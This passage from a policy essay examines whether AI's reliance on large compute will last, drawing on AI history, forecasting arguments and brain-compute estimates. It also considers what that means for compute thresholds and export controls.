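- 0 ≤ θ, so that two zeros give 0
- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so that a single 1 gives 1
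- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that two ones give 0

If each weight is above θ, their sum is above 2θ. Since θ can't be negative, the sum is also above θ, which breaks the last condition. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but nobody at the time had a reliable rule for training a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, shows that the field was in trouble years before 1969. That year Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits of this kind and is usually blamed for killing the field. A review from 1961 already discussed "exclusive or" and the missing training rule. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding such a rule. By the mid-1960s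 the group was having more success using its single-layer learning rule in antennas, and other engineers later used the rule in telephone modems. Researchers at the nearby Stanford Research Institute gave up on neural networks around 1965 or 1966 and turned to symbolic AI, which works with rules and facts that people write down.

Rosenblatt kept working until his death in 1971, but he could not get the money for large machines. The Office of Naval Research, his main backer, could offer around $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, could give millions but had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines without seeming to make progress, and that he and Papert then started working out what the machines could do.

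In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people came to believe Minsky and Papert's book had settled the debate over neural networks because symbolic AI rose and became accepted as the legitimate approach. That seems right about networks with several layers, about which Minsky and Papert had only a pessimistic intuition that later proved wrong. It explains less about why people left the field, since several groups had already tried and failed to train such networks.

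More compute might not have saved the perceptron. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt while at the Office of Naval Research, thought that a large machine would have been pointless, and noted that engineers could not yet put large numbers of transistors on one chip. Neural networks returned in the late 1980s with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to adjust the weights in every layer.

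The shift from perceptrons to symbolic methods is the closest AI has come to turning away from compute, because symbolic methods relied on human knowledge and dominated the field for about two decades. But perceptrons had never improved much with scale, so the field depended little on scale before the shift.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Symbolic AI had a commercial boom in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how "knowledge engineers" built them by interviewing a specialist, writing down candidate rules, running these on test cases and correcting the rules that led to mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the idea, claimed that a few hundred rules could match a skilled professional's judgement.

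The most famous expert system was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans. It started with 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Many researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language well suited to logical expressions, and two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it.

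Expert systems failed largely because they needed so much upkeep. They were meant to replace scarce experts, but companies had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, according to *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online teaching text, says the machines lost their economic advantage once ordinary workstations became fast enough for most AI work. Neither source is strong, but the explanation is plausible because makers of ordinary computers could spread their costs over far more customers.

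Expert systems fell out of favour even though computers got faster. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, launched in 1983, assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for wide use once hardware improved. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the programme's flagship project, a self-driving vehicle, and it later moved its computing research from logical to numerical processing. AI researchers went on to use far more computing power, but an export control that covered only Lisp machines, computers built to run the Lisp programming language, would have become useless within a few years.

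### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan made a similar bet on a national scale in 1982, when its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project. The official goal, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, was to develop computers for "knowledge-based information processing". Engineers built prototypes that drew many logical inferences in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

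A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project was ending with many of its goals unmet. The computer industry had moved in another direction, and Japanese companies did not want the technology. The government offered to give the software away, even to foreigners.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the Fifth Generation computer project as basic research for the world's benefit, and say that it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. That answers the complaint that it had no commercial success, but the project was also a technical disappointment. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The project did train hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, in advanced computer science.

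The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project were right that AI would need parallel hardware but wrong about what the hardware would do. They expected it to perform logical inferences. Today's AI chips also carry out many operations at once, but they mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers. A government that correctly predicted in 1982 that parallel computing would be important could still have bought, or restricted, the wrong machines.

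### Kernel methods and recurrent networks

In the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks competed with other methods that learn from data. One was the support vector machine, the best-known kernel method, which classifies a new example by its similarity to selected training examples. Its training is more reliable because it finds the best solution for a given measure of similarity, while training a neural network can produce a poor one.

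This was harder to keep up as datasets grew. The exact version of the method may have to compare every pair of training examples, or about 500 billion comparisons for a million images and 100 times as many for ten million. In image recognition, researchers also had to design the features it compared by hand. Deep networks learn the features themselves and can process the data in small batches. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used one to win the annual ImageNet competition for image recognition by more than 10 percentage points, according to *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019).

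Recurrent networks such as the LSTM lost their lead in language after 2017. They tended to lose track of distant words, although their running memory could in principle cover a text of any length. They also had to read each text in order, which left much of a parallel chip idle during training. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

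In both cases, the new method replaced the old one largely because it made better use of additional data and compute, so AI came to depend more on scale.

### What a count of papers can show

Hao tried to measure these changes for MIT Technology Review by tracking the words in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the "artificial intelligence" section of a large open archive, up to November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" declined in the 2000s while "data" and "learning" rose. Mentions of neural networks rose sharply in the early 2010s, and mentions of reinforcement learning did the same a few years later.

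Hao concluded that a different technique had dominated each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. Most of the decade has now passed, and deep learning is more dominant than when he said this.

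The data show a shift from rules to learning fairclearly, but they don't establish a ten-year cycle in which one method dominated each decade. The archive's AI section goes back only to 1993, so the first three periods of dominance come from general history, not from the count. Hao also describes "steady competition" between several methods in the 1990s and 2000s, which doesn't fit that cycle. The papers are only a fraction of the research done in those years, and an abstract that mentions a method may be criticising it. Word counts also don't measure how much compute anybody used.

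### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees a different pattern in the same history. He argues that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers first build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps for a while and then stops. Eventually, somebody overtakes them with a method based on search or learning and far more computation.

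Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" uses well-chosen examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, a program that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In a speech-recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

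Expert systems fit Sutton's lesson too. Perceptrons fit it only over a very long period, because handwritten rules beat a general learning method for about two decades. A regulator whose rules assumed that compute determined capability would have been wrong throughout those decades. The lesson also leaves room for human design, such as the Transformer. Sutton says that modern vision networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances, but convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern is worth looking for anywhere in an image.

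The argument also depends on compute continuing to get cheaper. Sutton thinks researchers mistakenly treat the available compute as fixed, when much more will become available soon after a typical project ends. If compute growth slows around the end of this decade, as seems likely, researchers will have longer to show what methods that use less compute can do before a larger training run outperforms them.

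### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives luck a much larger role. Hooker says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Deep learning is Hooker's main example. Most of its components existed decades before it succeeded, but ordinary processors were badly suited to it. They ran instructions one at a time and lost time moving data to and from memory, while neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications that can be done in parallel. Specialised neural-network chips appeared in the 1980s and 1990s but had too few buyers to survive. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processors, made for video games, did this work very well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. Hooker reports that a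 paper published a year later solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Hardware was only part of the problem in the 1960s. The groups at Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute also lacked a method for training networks with several layers. They were still looking for one in the middle of the decade, although Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963.

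Hooker thinks the hardware lottery continues and that specialised AI chips have made it matter more. Capsule networks, an experimental design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. When she wrote, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, which made economic sense only if the chip would be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore build for methods that are already successful, which makes those methods cheaper to use and their rivals harder to test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) makes the same point about Transformers, and warns that researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion because those methods lack efficient hardware.

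*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware. It recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market to build for. This is easier for a company that designs its own chips, as Google does, than for a university group. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, so capsule networks may just not be very good.

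Sutton's and Hooker's arguments have different implications for regulators. If Sutton is right, whatever replaces current methods will probably also need a lot of compute, and it will still make sense to count FLOP. If Hooker is right, current methods may last longer than their merits justify, but their successor could run best on hardware that isn't on any list of controlled chips. The record supports Sutton's account of what eventually happens and Hooker's explanation of why it can take so long.

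### A base rate from age alone

There is a way to estimate how long an approach will last without knowing anything about it except its age. Suppose it lasts L years in total, and somebody observes it at a random moment in that time, when its age is T. Then T is equally likely to be any fraction of L, so the chance that T is at least a fraction f of L is 1 − f. The approach will end within t more years if L is at most T + t, which means that T is at least T/(T + t) of L. The chance of this is

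P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The approach has a 25% chance of being abandoned within another third of its present age, and a 50% chance of being abandoned before its age doubles. It has a 10% chance of lasting at least another nine times its present age.

Scott Alexander uses this kind of reasoning, which he calls Lindy's Law, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is responding to people who say that human-level AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. The Transformer is nine years old, so his middle estimate for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, his middle estimate is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within about five.

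The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| What might end | Start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Scaling as the main strategy | 2020 | 6 | 33% | 45% | 63% |
| Transformers | 2017 | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Neural networks | 1958 | 68 | 4% | 7% | 13% |

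The 2020 date comes from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whom Transformer quotes as calling 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling". A current language model fits the description in every row, so the formula gives a five-year chance of 7% to 71%, depending on which description one picks. Dependence on compute has no obvious starting date either. Sutton would trace it back through most of the history of AI, which would make it look very durable.

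Choosing a reference class is just as difficult. If Hao's decades were typical, deep learning should have lost its lead by about 2022. Alexander instead lists landmarks, from neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning, the Transformer, chatbots and reasoning models. A modern chatbot uses all of them, so each landmark added to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. The gap between additions may help predict when the next one will come, but it is little help in predicting when AI will stop needing compute.

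Sources disagree about whether AI research slumped in the 1970s. *AI winter* lists a slump from 1974 to 1980, while an article in Communications of the ACM argues that research grew steadily through the 1970s and that this winter never happened. A list of abandoned methods also makes AI methods in general look short-lived, because it leaves out the methods still in use.

The formula also treats a year of research in 1975 the same as a year in 2026, though far more people now work on AI. *The Pulse of AI Research* collected 105,983 papers from four sections of the archive Hao used, covering only the 15 months to March 2026. Suppose the number of researchers has grown by an illustrative 20% a year since 2017 and will keep growing at that rate, and that the chance of the Transformer being replaced depends on total research effort rather than time. Then the next three years will contain nearly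 as much effort as the past nine, and the chance that something replaces the Transformer in that time rises from 25% to 47%.

Alexander considers this and thinks change will probably come faster than Lindy's Law predicts. He also mentions the opposite effect, that the easiest discoveries come first, and says that growth in the number of researchers usually cancels it out. If so, calendar years are the right measure. More researchers also may not mean a faster replacement, because most of them work on improving current methods, and Alexander expects leading companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as scaling works. In that case, the date of the next paradigm depends mostly on when scaling stalls, and the Transformer's age is poor evidence about that.

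His most important claim for compute controls is that a new paradigm would let scaling continue from wherever it had stopped. He says the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and that a successor could use the large clusters companies already have. Hooker's work suggests this would not hold if the new method ran badly on existing chips, because companies would first have to spend years developing others.

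The historical cases give a rough estimate of how likely a replacement is to end the dependence on compute. If the Fifth Generation project counts as part of symbolic AI, the record contains four replacements: perceptrons by symbolic AI, symbolic AI by statistical learning, kernel methods by deep learning, and recurrent networks by Transformers. At most one of them, the first, made AI less reliant on compute. A standard rule for small samples estimates the chance of an event that has happened k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives one in six if the perceptron case does not count and one in three if it does. Multiplying by the 36% chance that something replaces Transformers within five years gives about a 6% or 12% chance that a replacement ends the dependence on compute in that time.

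Neither figure is very reliable, because four cases is a small sample and the 36% has all the weaknesses of the formula used to calculate it. But both are well below 36%, and people who treat the end of the Transformer as the end of compute governance overlook that difference.

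## Whether a successor to current methods would need less compute

Many AI researchers doubt that larger language models will lead to human-level AI. Their doubt is weak evidence that a successor would need less compute, because most of the alternatives they favour would also use a great many chips. A few would not, and there is an argument that human-level AI could eventually run on a gaming computer.

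### What experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the best-known survey in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Most respondents were academics, who can't train frontier models. The survey had no question about whether supplying whatever current approaches lack would take more compute or less, so a respondent could doubt those approaches and still expect bigger data centres.

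AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel to assess the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but says limits on data and compute are now shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel thinks compute for frontier models costs too much, and expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

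Giving models more time to reason uses more compute, so the panel is partly predicting that developers will use their chips differently. A high price means fewer companies can afford to work at the frontier, but progress still depends on compute. The 12 panel members include Sara Hooker, who is well known for arguing against scaling. The members admit that few people predicted the last five years correctly.

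Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on the narrower question of whether "a Transformer-like model" would still lead on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet against him. The terms date from March 2022, when Rush set up *transformers-bet* (2022), the code for the wager's web page.

Frankle will very probably win. Leading open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are Transformers. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model according to thezvi's *AI #197*, but nothing public suggests that the company has abandoned the Transformer. Forecasters were less sure. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* stood at 90% in February 2025, with only 16 forecasters. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, stood at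 64% in April 2026.

Some of that doubt is about definitions. One trader on Manifold asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count as long as each expert is a Transformer. Another asked about hybrids like Jamba, which combines Transformer layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text, and got no clear ruling. A third stopped betting against Frankle because researchers seemed to be working on reinforcement learning rather than network design.

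People are less confident about the longer term. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026, even though its definition includes several variants of the original design. But a hybrid just outside the definition might need as many chips as a Transformer, so neither market helps much in predicting how much compute AI will need.

### How the main alternatives would use compute

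Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is pursuing world models, which learn how the world changes and use that to predict the results of actions. His design, JEPA, compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts only that, whereas a language model predicts each token and a video generator predicts each pixel. JEPA doesn't have to predict details such as how every leaf on a tree will move, which saves a lot of calculation.

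The saving can be large. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model took 16 seconds to plan each robot movement, while a rival model that generated video took about four minutes. But video is far more plentiful than text, so a developer who uses compute more efficiently also has much more data to train on. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, wants to go beyond short physical tasks to general planning, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

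World models also appeal to people who think current AI learns too slowly. A writer for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since a teenager has already spent years learning how objects move. A system that learned from less experience would not necessarily use less compute, because it might replace some of that experience with computation by simulating thousands of possible actions before trying one.

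The largest companies are also working on world models. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world". Shapira's *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* discusses Genie 4, DeepMind's latest interactive world model.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks that current models generalise much worse than people and that the field has returned to an "age of research" in which ideas are scarcer than chips. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a researcher needs some compute to prove an idea, but not the largest amount ever used. His examples included AlexNet, the Hinton group's winning ImageNet network, which was trained on only two graphics processors. Sutskever has said little publicly about which ideas he is pursuing. But he describes the new period as research "with big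 computers", which suggests that full use of a discovery would still need a lot of compute, even if making it might not.

Rich Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, make the clearest case for a successor that needs more compute. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that AI systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by practising.

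Silver's earlier system AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It used 5,000 of Google's chips to play the games and only 64 newer ones to adjust the network. Work like playing the games is easy to spread out, as with INTELLECT-2, so learning from experience could take more compute in total while making a single large cluster less important.

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has advocated them for years. About 60% of respondents to a question in the AAAI study thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a small language model adds a new point or line to a geometry diagram, a rule-based program derives everything that follows, and the two take turns until they find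 a proof. In 2024 it solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaGeometry's network had only about 150 million parameters, so training it took little compute by frontier standards. But DeepMind also used around 100,000 ordinary processors for three days to generate practice problems. Rule-based search tends to run better on ordinary processors, which many more companies own, than on AI chips. But it needs exact rules, which geometry has and medicine mostly lacks. If developers use a large language model to handle whatever the rules don't cover, they will still need large training runs.

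The most conservative possibility is an improved network design. A standard Transformer compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the compute for those comparisons. Hybrid designs avoid much of this work, so they need less compute for long texts. They save less on the rest of the calculation, which grows with the number of parameters, and a developer can use the saved compute to train a larger model.

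These possibilities would affect the three dependences differently:

| Compute needed | Possible successor | Scale | Centralised training | Concentrated chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Learning from experience, large world models | Continues | Weakens if most of the work is generating experience | Continues |
| Similar | New network designs, hybrids | Continues | Continues | Continues if the design suits existing chips |
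| Less, and partly on ordinary processors | Neurosymbolic systems | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Far less | A brain-like learning method | Ends for a fixed level of capability | Ends | Stops mattering much |

The sorting is a judgement, and a method could change rows as it develops. LeCun's design might begin as a way to control robots with little compute and later lead to the largest training runs in history. Only a method in the last row would undermine compute controls altogether.

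### Byrnes's argument for a brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes the fullest argument for that last possibility in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects somebody to discover a learning method that is similar to the brain's and needs very little compute. His argument has five main premises.

**Language models will not get there first.** Byrnes thinks today's models rely on knowledge people have already written down and lack the human ability to keep building new understanding in an unfamiliar field. This premise looks weaker than it did in 2025, since language models have begun to produce new mathematics. These models could also find the new method themselves, and it would then come from a company with a lot of compute.

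Two facts suggest that human intelligence comes from one fairly simple, general learning method more than from a collection of special tricks. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a broadly similar structure throughout, and people use it for reading and quantum physics, which evolution can't have prepared them for.

The size of the genome gives this premise some support. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Even if the whole genome only described synapses, each bit would have to describe more than 16,000 of them. So people can't inherit anything like a trained network's weights, and must instead inherit a plan for the brain and a way of learning. But 6 billion bits can hold a very complicated plan, and neuroscientists disagree about how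 much built-in structure a baby's brain has.

**People can discover the method and program it.** The brain proves that such a method exists, but not that anybody will find it soon. Critics ask why nobody has found it already if it is so simple and powerful. Byrnes replies that the same could be asked about every method before its discovery. His reply is fair, but it would hold equally well if the discovery were 50 years away.

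Byrnes thinks a successor to current methods would need little hardware: a single gaming graphics card is probably enough to run a human-level system at human speed, and training one would also take little compute by current standards. Most evidence from other sources on this claim consists of estimates of how much calculation the brain does.

**Very little work separates an unimpressive version from a superhuman one.** Byrnes expects the successor to current methods to look like an academic curiosity until shortly before it overtakes people. Language models, by contrast, improved in public over several years, and each release gave some warning of the next. This is the most speculative of the five premises, because a method that could learn almost anything would presumably have commercial uses earlier, and investors would notice. But if he is right, governments would have little time to respond.

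The conclusion requires all five premises. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. These figures are too low because the premises are not really independent: a simple method is easier to find and probably needs less compute to run. Compute controls could also be in danger even if some of the premises were false. For example, a method that needed little compute would still be very hard to contain even if it gave plenty of warning.

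### How much computing the brain does

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the evidence on the fourth premise in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses:

- The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each handles an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second.
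- Reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP.

Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the high ones 10¹⁷. Carlsmith also compared parts of the brain with artificial systems that do similar jobs, and considered physical limits on how much the brain could compute with the energy it uses. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%.

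Two chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach his middle figure. Training is a separate question. One crude approach, which Ajeya Cotra used as one of several in her forecasts of advanced AI, is to count the calculation a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do about 10²⁴ operations. The next table repeats this for other estimates and gives the time that 1,000 such chips would need:

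| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Compared with Grok 4's training | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 | about 6 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | about 23 days |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | about 6 years |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times | about 60,000 years |

The middle estimate is close to the compute used to train Llama 2 70B in 2023, and about twice that used for Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralised way. Even the estimate in the third row is below the training compute of today's frontier models. If a brain-like method exists and needs roughly as much compute as a brain, many organisations already have enough hardware to use it.

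There are several reasons to expect a higher figure. A newborn brain starts with a design that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and Cotra estimated that all nervous systems together performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in that time. Researchers won't have to repeat evolution's search, because they can reason about their designs and study real brains. But they will run many failed experiments before one works, and the table includes only the compute for the successful one.

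Memory could be a bigger obstacle than speed. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, which is the memory of about 1,250 Nvidia H100 chips and far more than a gaming card has. Byrnes answers that a program only has to do what the brain does and doesn't have to copy every synapse, much as a calculator adds numbers without simulating a person adding. That is reasonable, but no one can say how much memory this would save until someone knows what the method is.

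Carlsmith's figures therefore make the fourth premise believable but do not show that it is true. They rule out the claim that human-level AI must need a gigawatt data centre, since a brain runs on about 20 watts.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (2025), by Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, tests how far a very small model can go. Its Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has almost 100,000 times as many.

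The model makes up for its small size by using the same network repeatedly. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. In one version, the network revises the notes six times and then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times. The computation therefore passes through 42 layers, although the network has only two. The model can repeat the whole procedure up to 16 times, improving its answer each time.

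Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the small model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model scored about 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 37% and 5%, and Grok 4 had scored about 67% and 16%. Training the small model took about three days on four H100s, which is at most about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a millionth of the estimate for Grok 4's training.

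Large models have since moved far ahead. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, measured the Tiny Recursive Model at 40% on the first version, at $1.76 a puzzle, and later measured Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98%, at $0.52 a puzzle. On the second version, the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 6% and Gemini about 77%. Gemini's price per puzzle leaves out the enormous cost of training it.

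The small model is also much more specialised than its scores suggest. It can't write a sentence, and its training included the example grids from the test puzzles, along with about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. Increasing its size from two layers to four made it worse at Sudoku, because the larger version memorised the limited training data.

The model shows that someone with four chips can beat most of the industry's language models on a hard, narrow task for a few months. If a dangerous capability were similarly narrow, a few months might be enough to do harm. But the model is weak evidence that general intelligence can be reached with little compute. A large developer can also copy its main idea, which is to reuse the same layers to compute for longer.

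### Whether the largest developers would benefit most

Supporters of compute controls can reply that the companies with the most chips would be the first to exploit any new method. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that if scaling stalls, a new paradigm will restart it after only "a few months of confusion" as frontier companies try out proposals they already have. A company with enough chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run could test a method that needs 10²⁴ FLOP about 1,000 times, or train one version with 1,000 times as much compute.

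These companies are also looking for new methods themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, to work on new AI architectures, as the publication Transformer reported in *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* He now leads its architecture research, according to 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him and some of his colleagues back from his start-up.

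The reply is convincing as a prediction about who will have the best AI. It fails in three situations.

The argument fails if the risk depends on a fixed level of capability. If a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can design a pathogen, it is just as dangerous when a larger company has a better system.

It also fails if the new method stops improving at a modest scale, as the Tiny Recursive Model did on Sudoku. The largest developers could then use their extra chips to run more copies of the same system, which is an advantage in business or research, but their model would be no better than anyone else's.

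In the third case, which worries Byrnes, the method looks unimpressive until just before it becomes powerful, so large companies may not notice it in time to copy it. A small group that kept its results secret could get well ahead of them. If it published, thousands of other groups could follow within weeks. The group's choice of whether to publish would then matter more than anyone's supply of chips.

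## How persistence changes the value of each kind of compute control

The brain-like method that Byrnes expects would make every compute control nearly useless. Smaller changes would make some controls useless but leave others almost as effective as before, so a government that expects one of the three dependences to end soon may still have good reason to use controls that rely on the other two.

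### Which failure hurts which control

| Control | If scale stops mattering | If training no longer needs large clusters | If chip supply spreads to many countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | Lose their purpose | Still apply, but developers can hide runs more easily | Little effect on companies at home |
| Training caps | Lose their purpose | Become very hard to enforce | Need more countries to agree |
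| Chip export controls | Lose most of their value, since buyers need few chips | Mostly keep their value | Fail once buyers have other suppliers |
| Equipment export controls | Lose most of their value, since old chips are good enough | Mostly keep their value | Fail once others make the equipment |
| Chip tracking | Loses most of its value | Becomes harder but more useful | Leaves gaps unless new chipmakers take part |

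These entries are judgements, and the least obvious is the one for chip tracking and large clusters. As long as a training run needs a giant data centre, inspectors can find it without a chip registry. If developers could spread the same run over 100 warehouses, inspectors might have no lead except a record of who bought the chips.

The first column describes a complete failure. A partial failure is already under way, in which reaching a given capability takes less compute than it used to but reaching the frontier still takes a great deal. This weakens compute caps aimed at a dangerous capability much more than export controls aimed at a rival country.

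Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware-based governance as a whole depends on concentrated chip manufacturing. That is true of export controls and mechanisms built into chips, but a government can require its own companies to report large training runs no matter who made the chips.

### The thresholds now in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical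 devices. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force.

California's SB 53, passed after the veto of SB 1047, also sets a compute threshold and took effect on 1 January 2026. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework each year.

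According to the estimates given earlier, Grok 4 exceeds both thresholds, and the largest Llama 3 model exceeds only the European one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp exceeds neither, although it scored close to Grok 4 on one benchmark index.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026 California's governor released recommendations for going further, which are not yet law. They include independent testing throughout training and deployment, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The power to cap self-improvement could stay useful even if compute became a poor guide to capability, because it would apply to how a company uses AI in its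 own research, which is hard to infer from a FLOP count.

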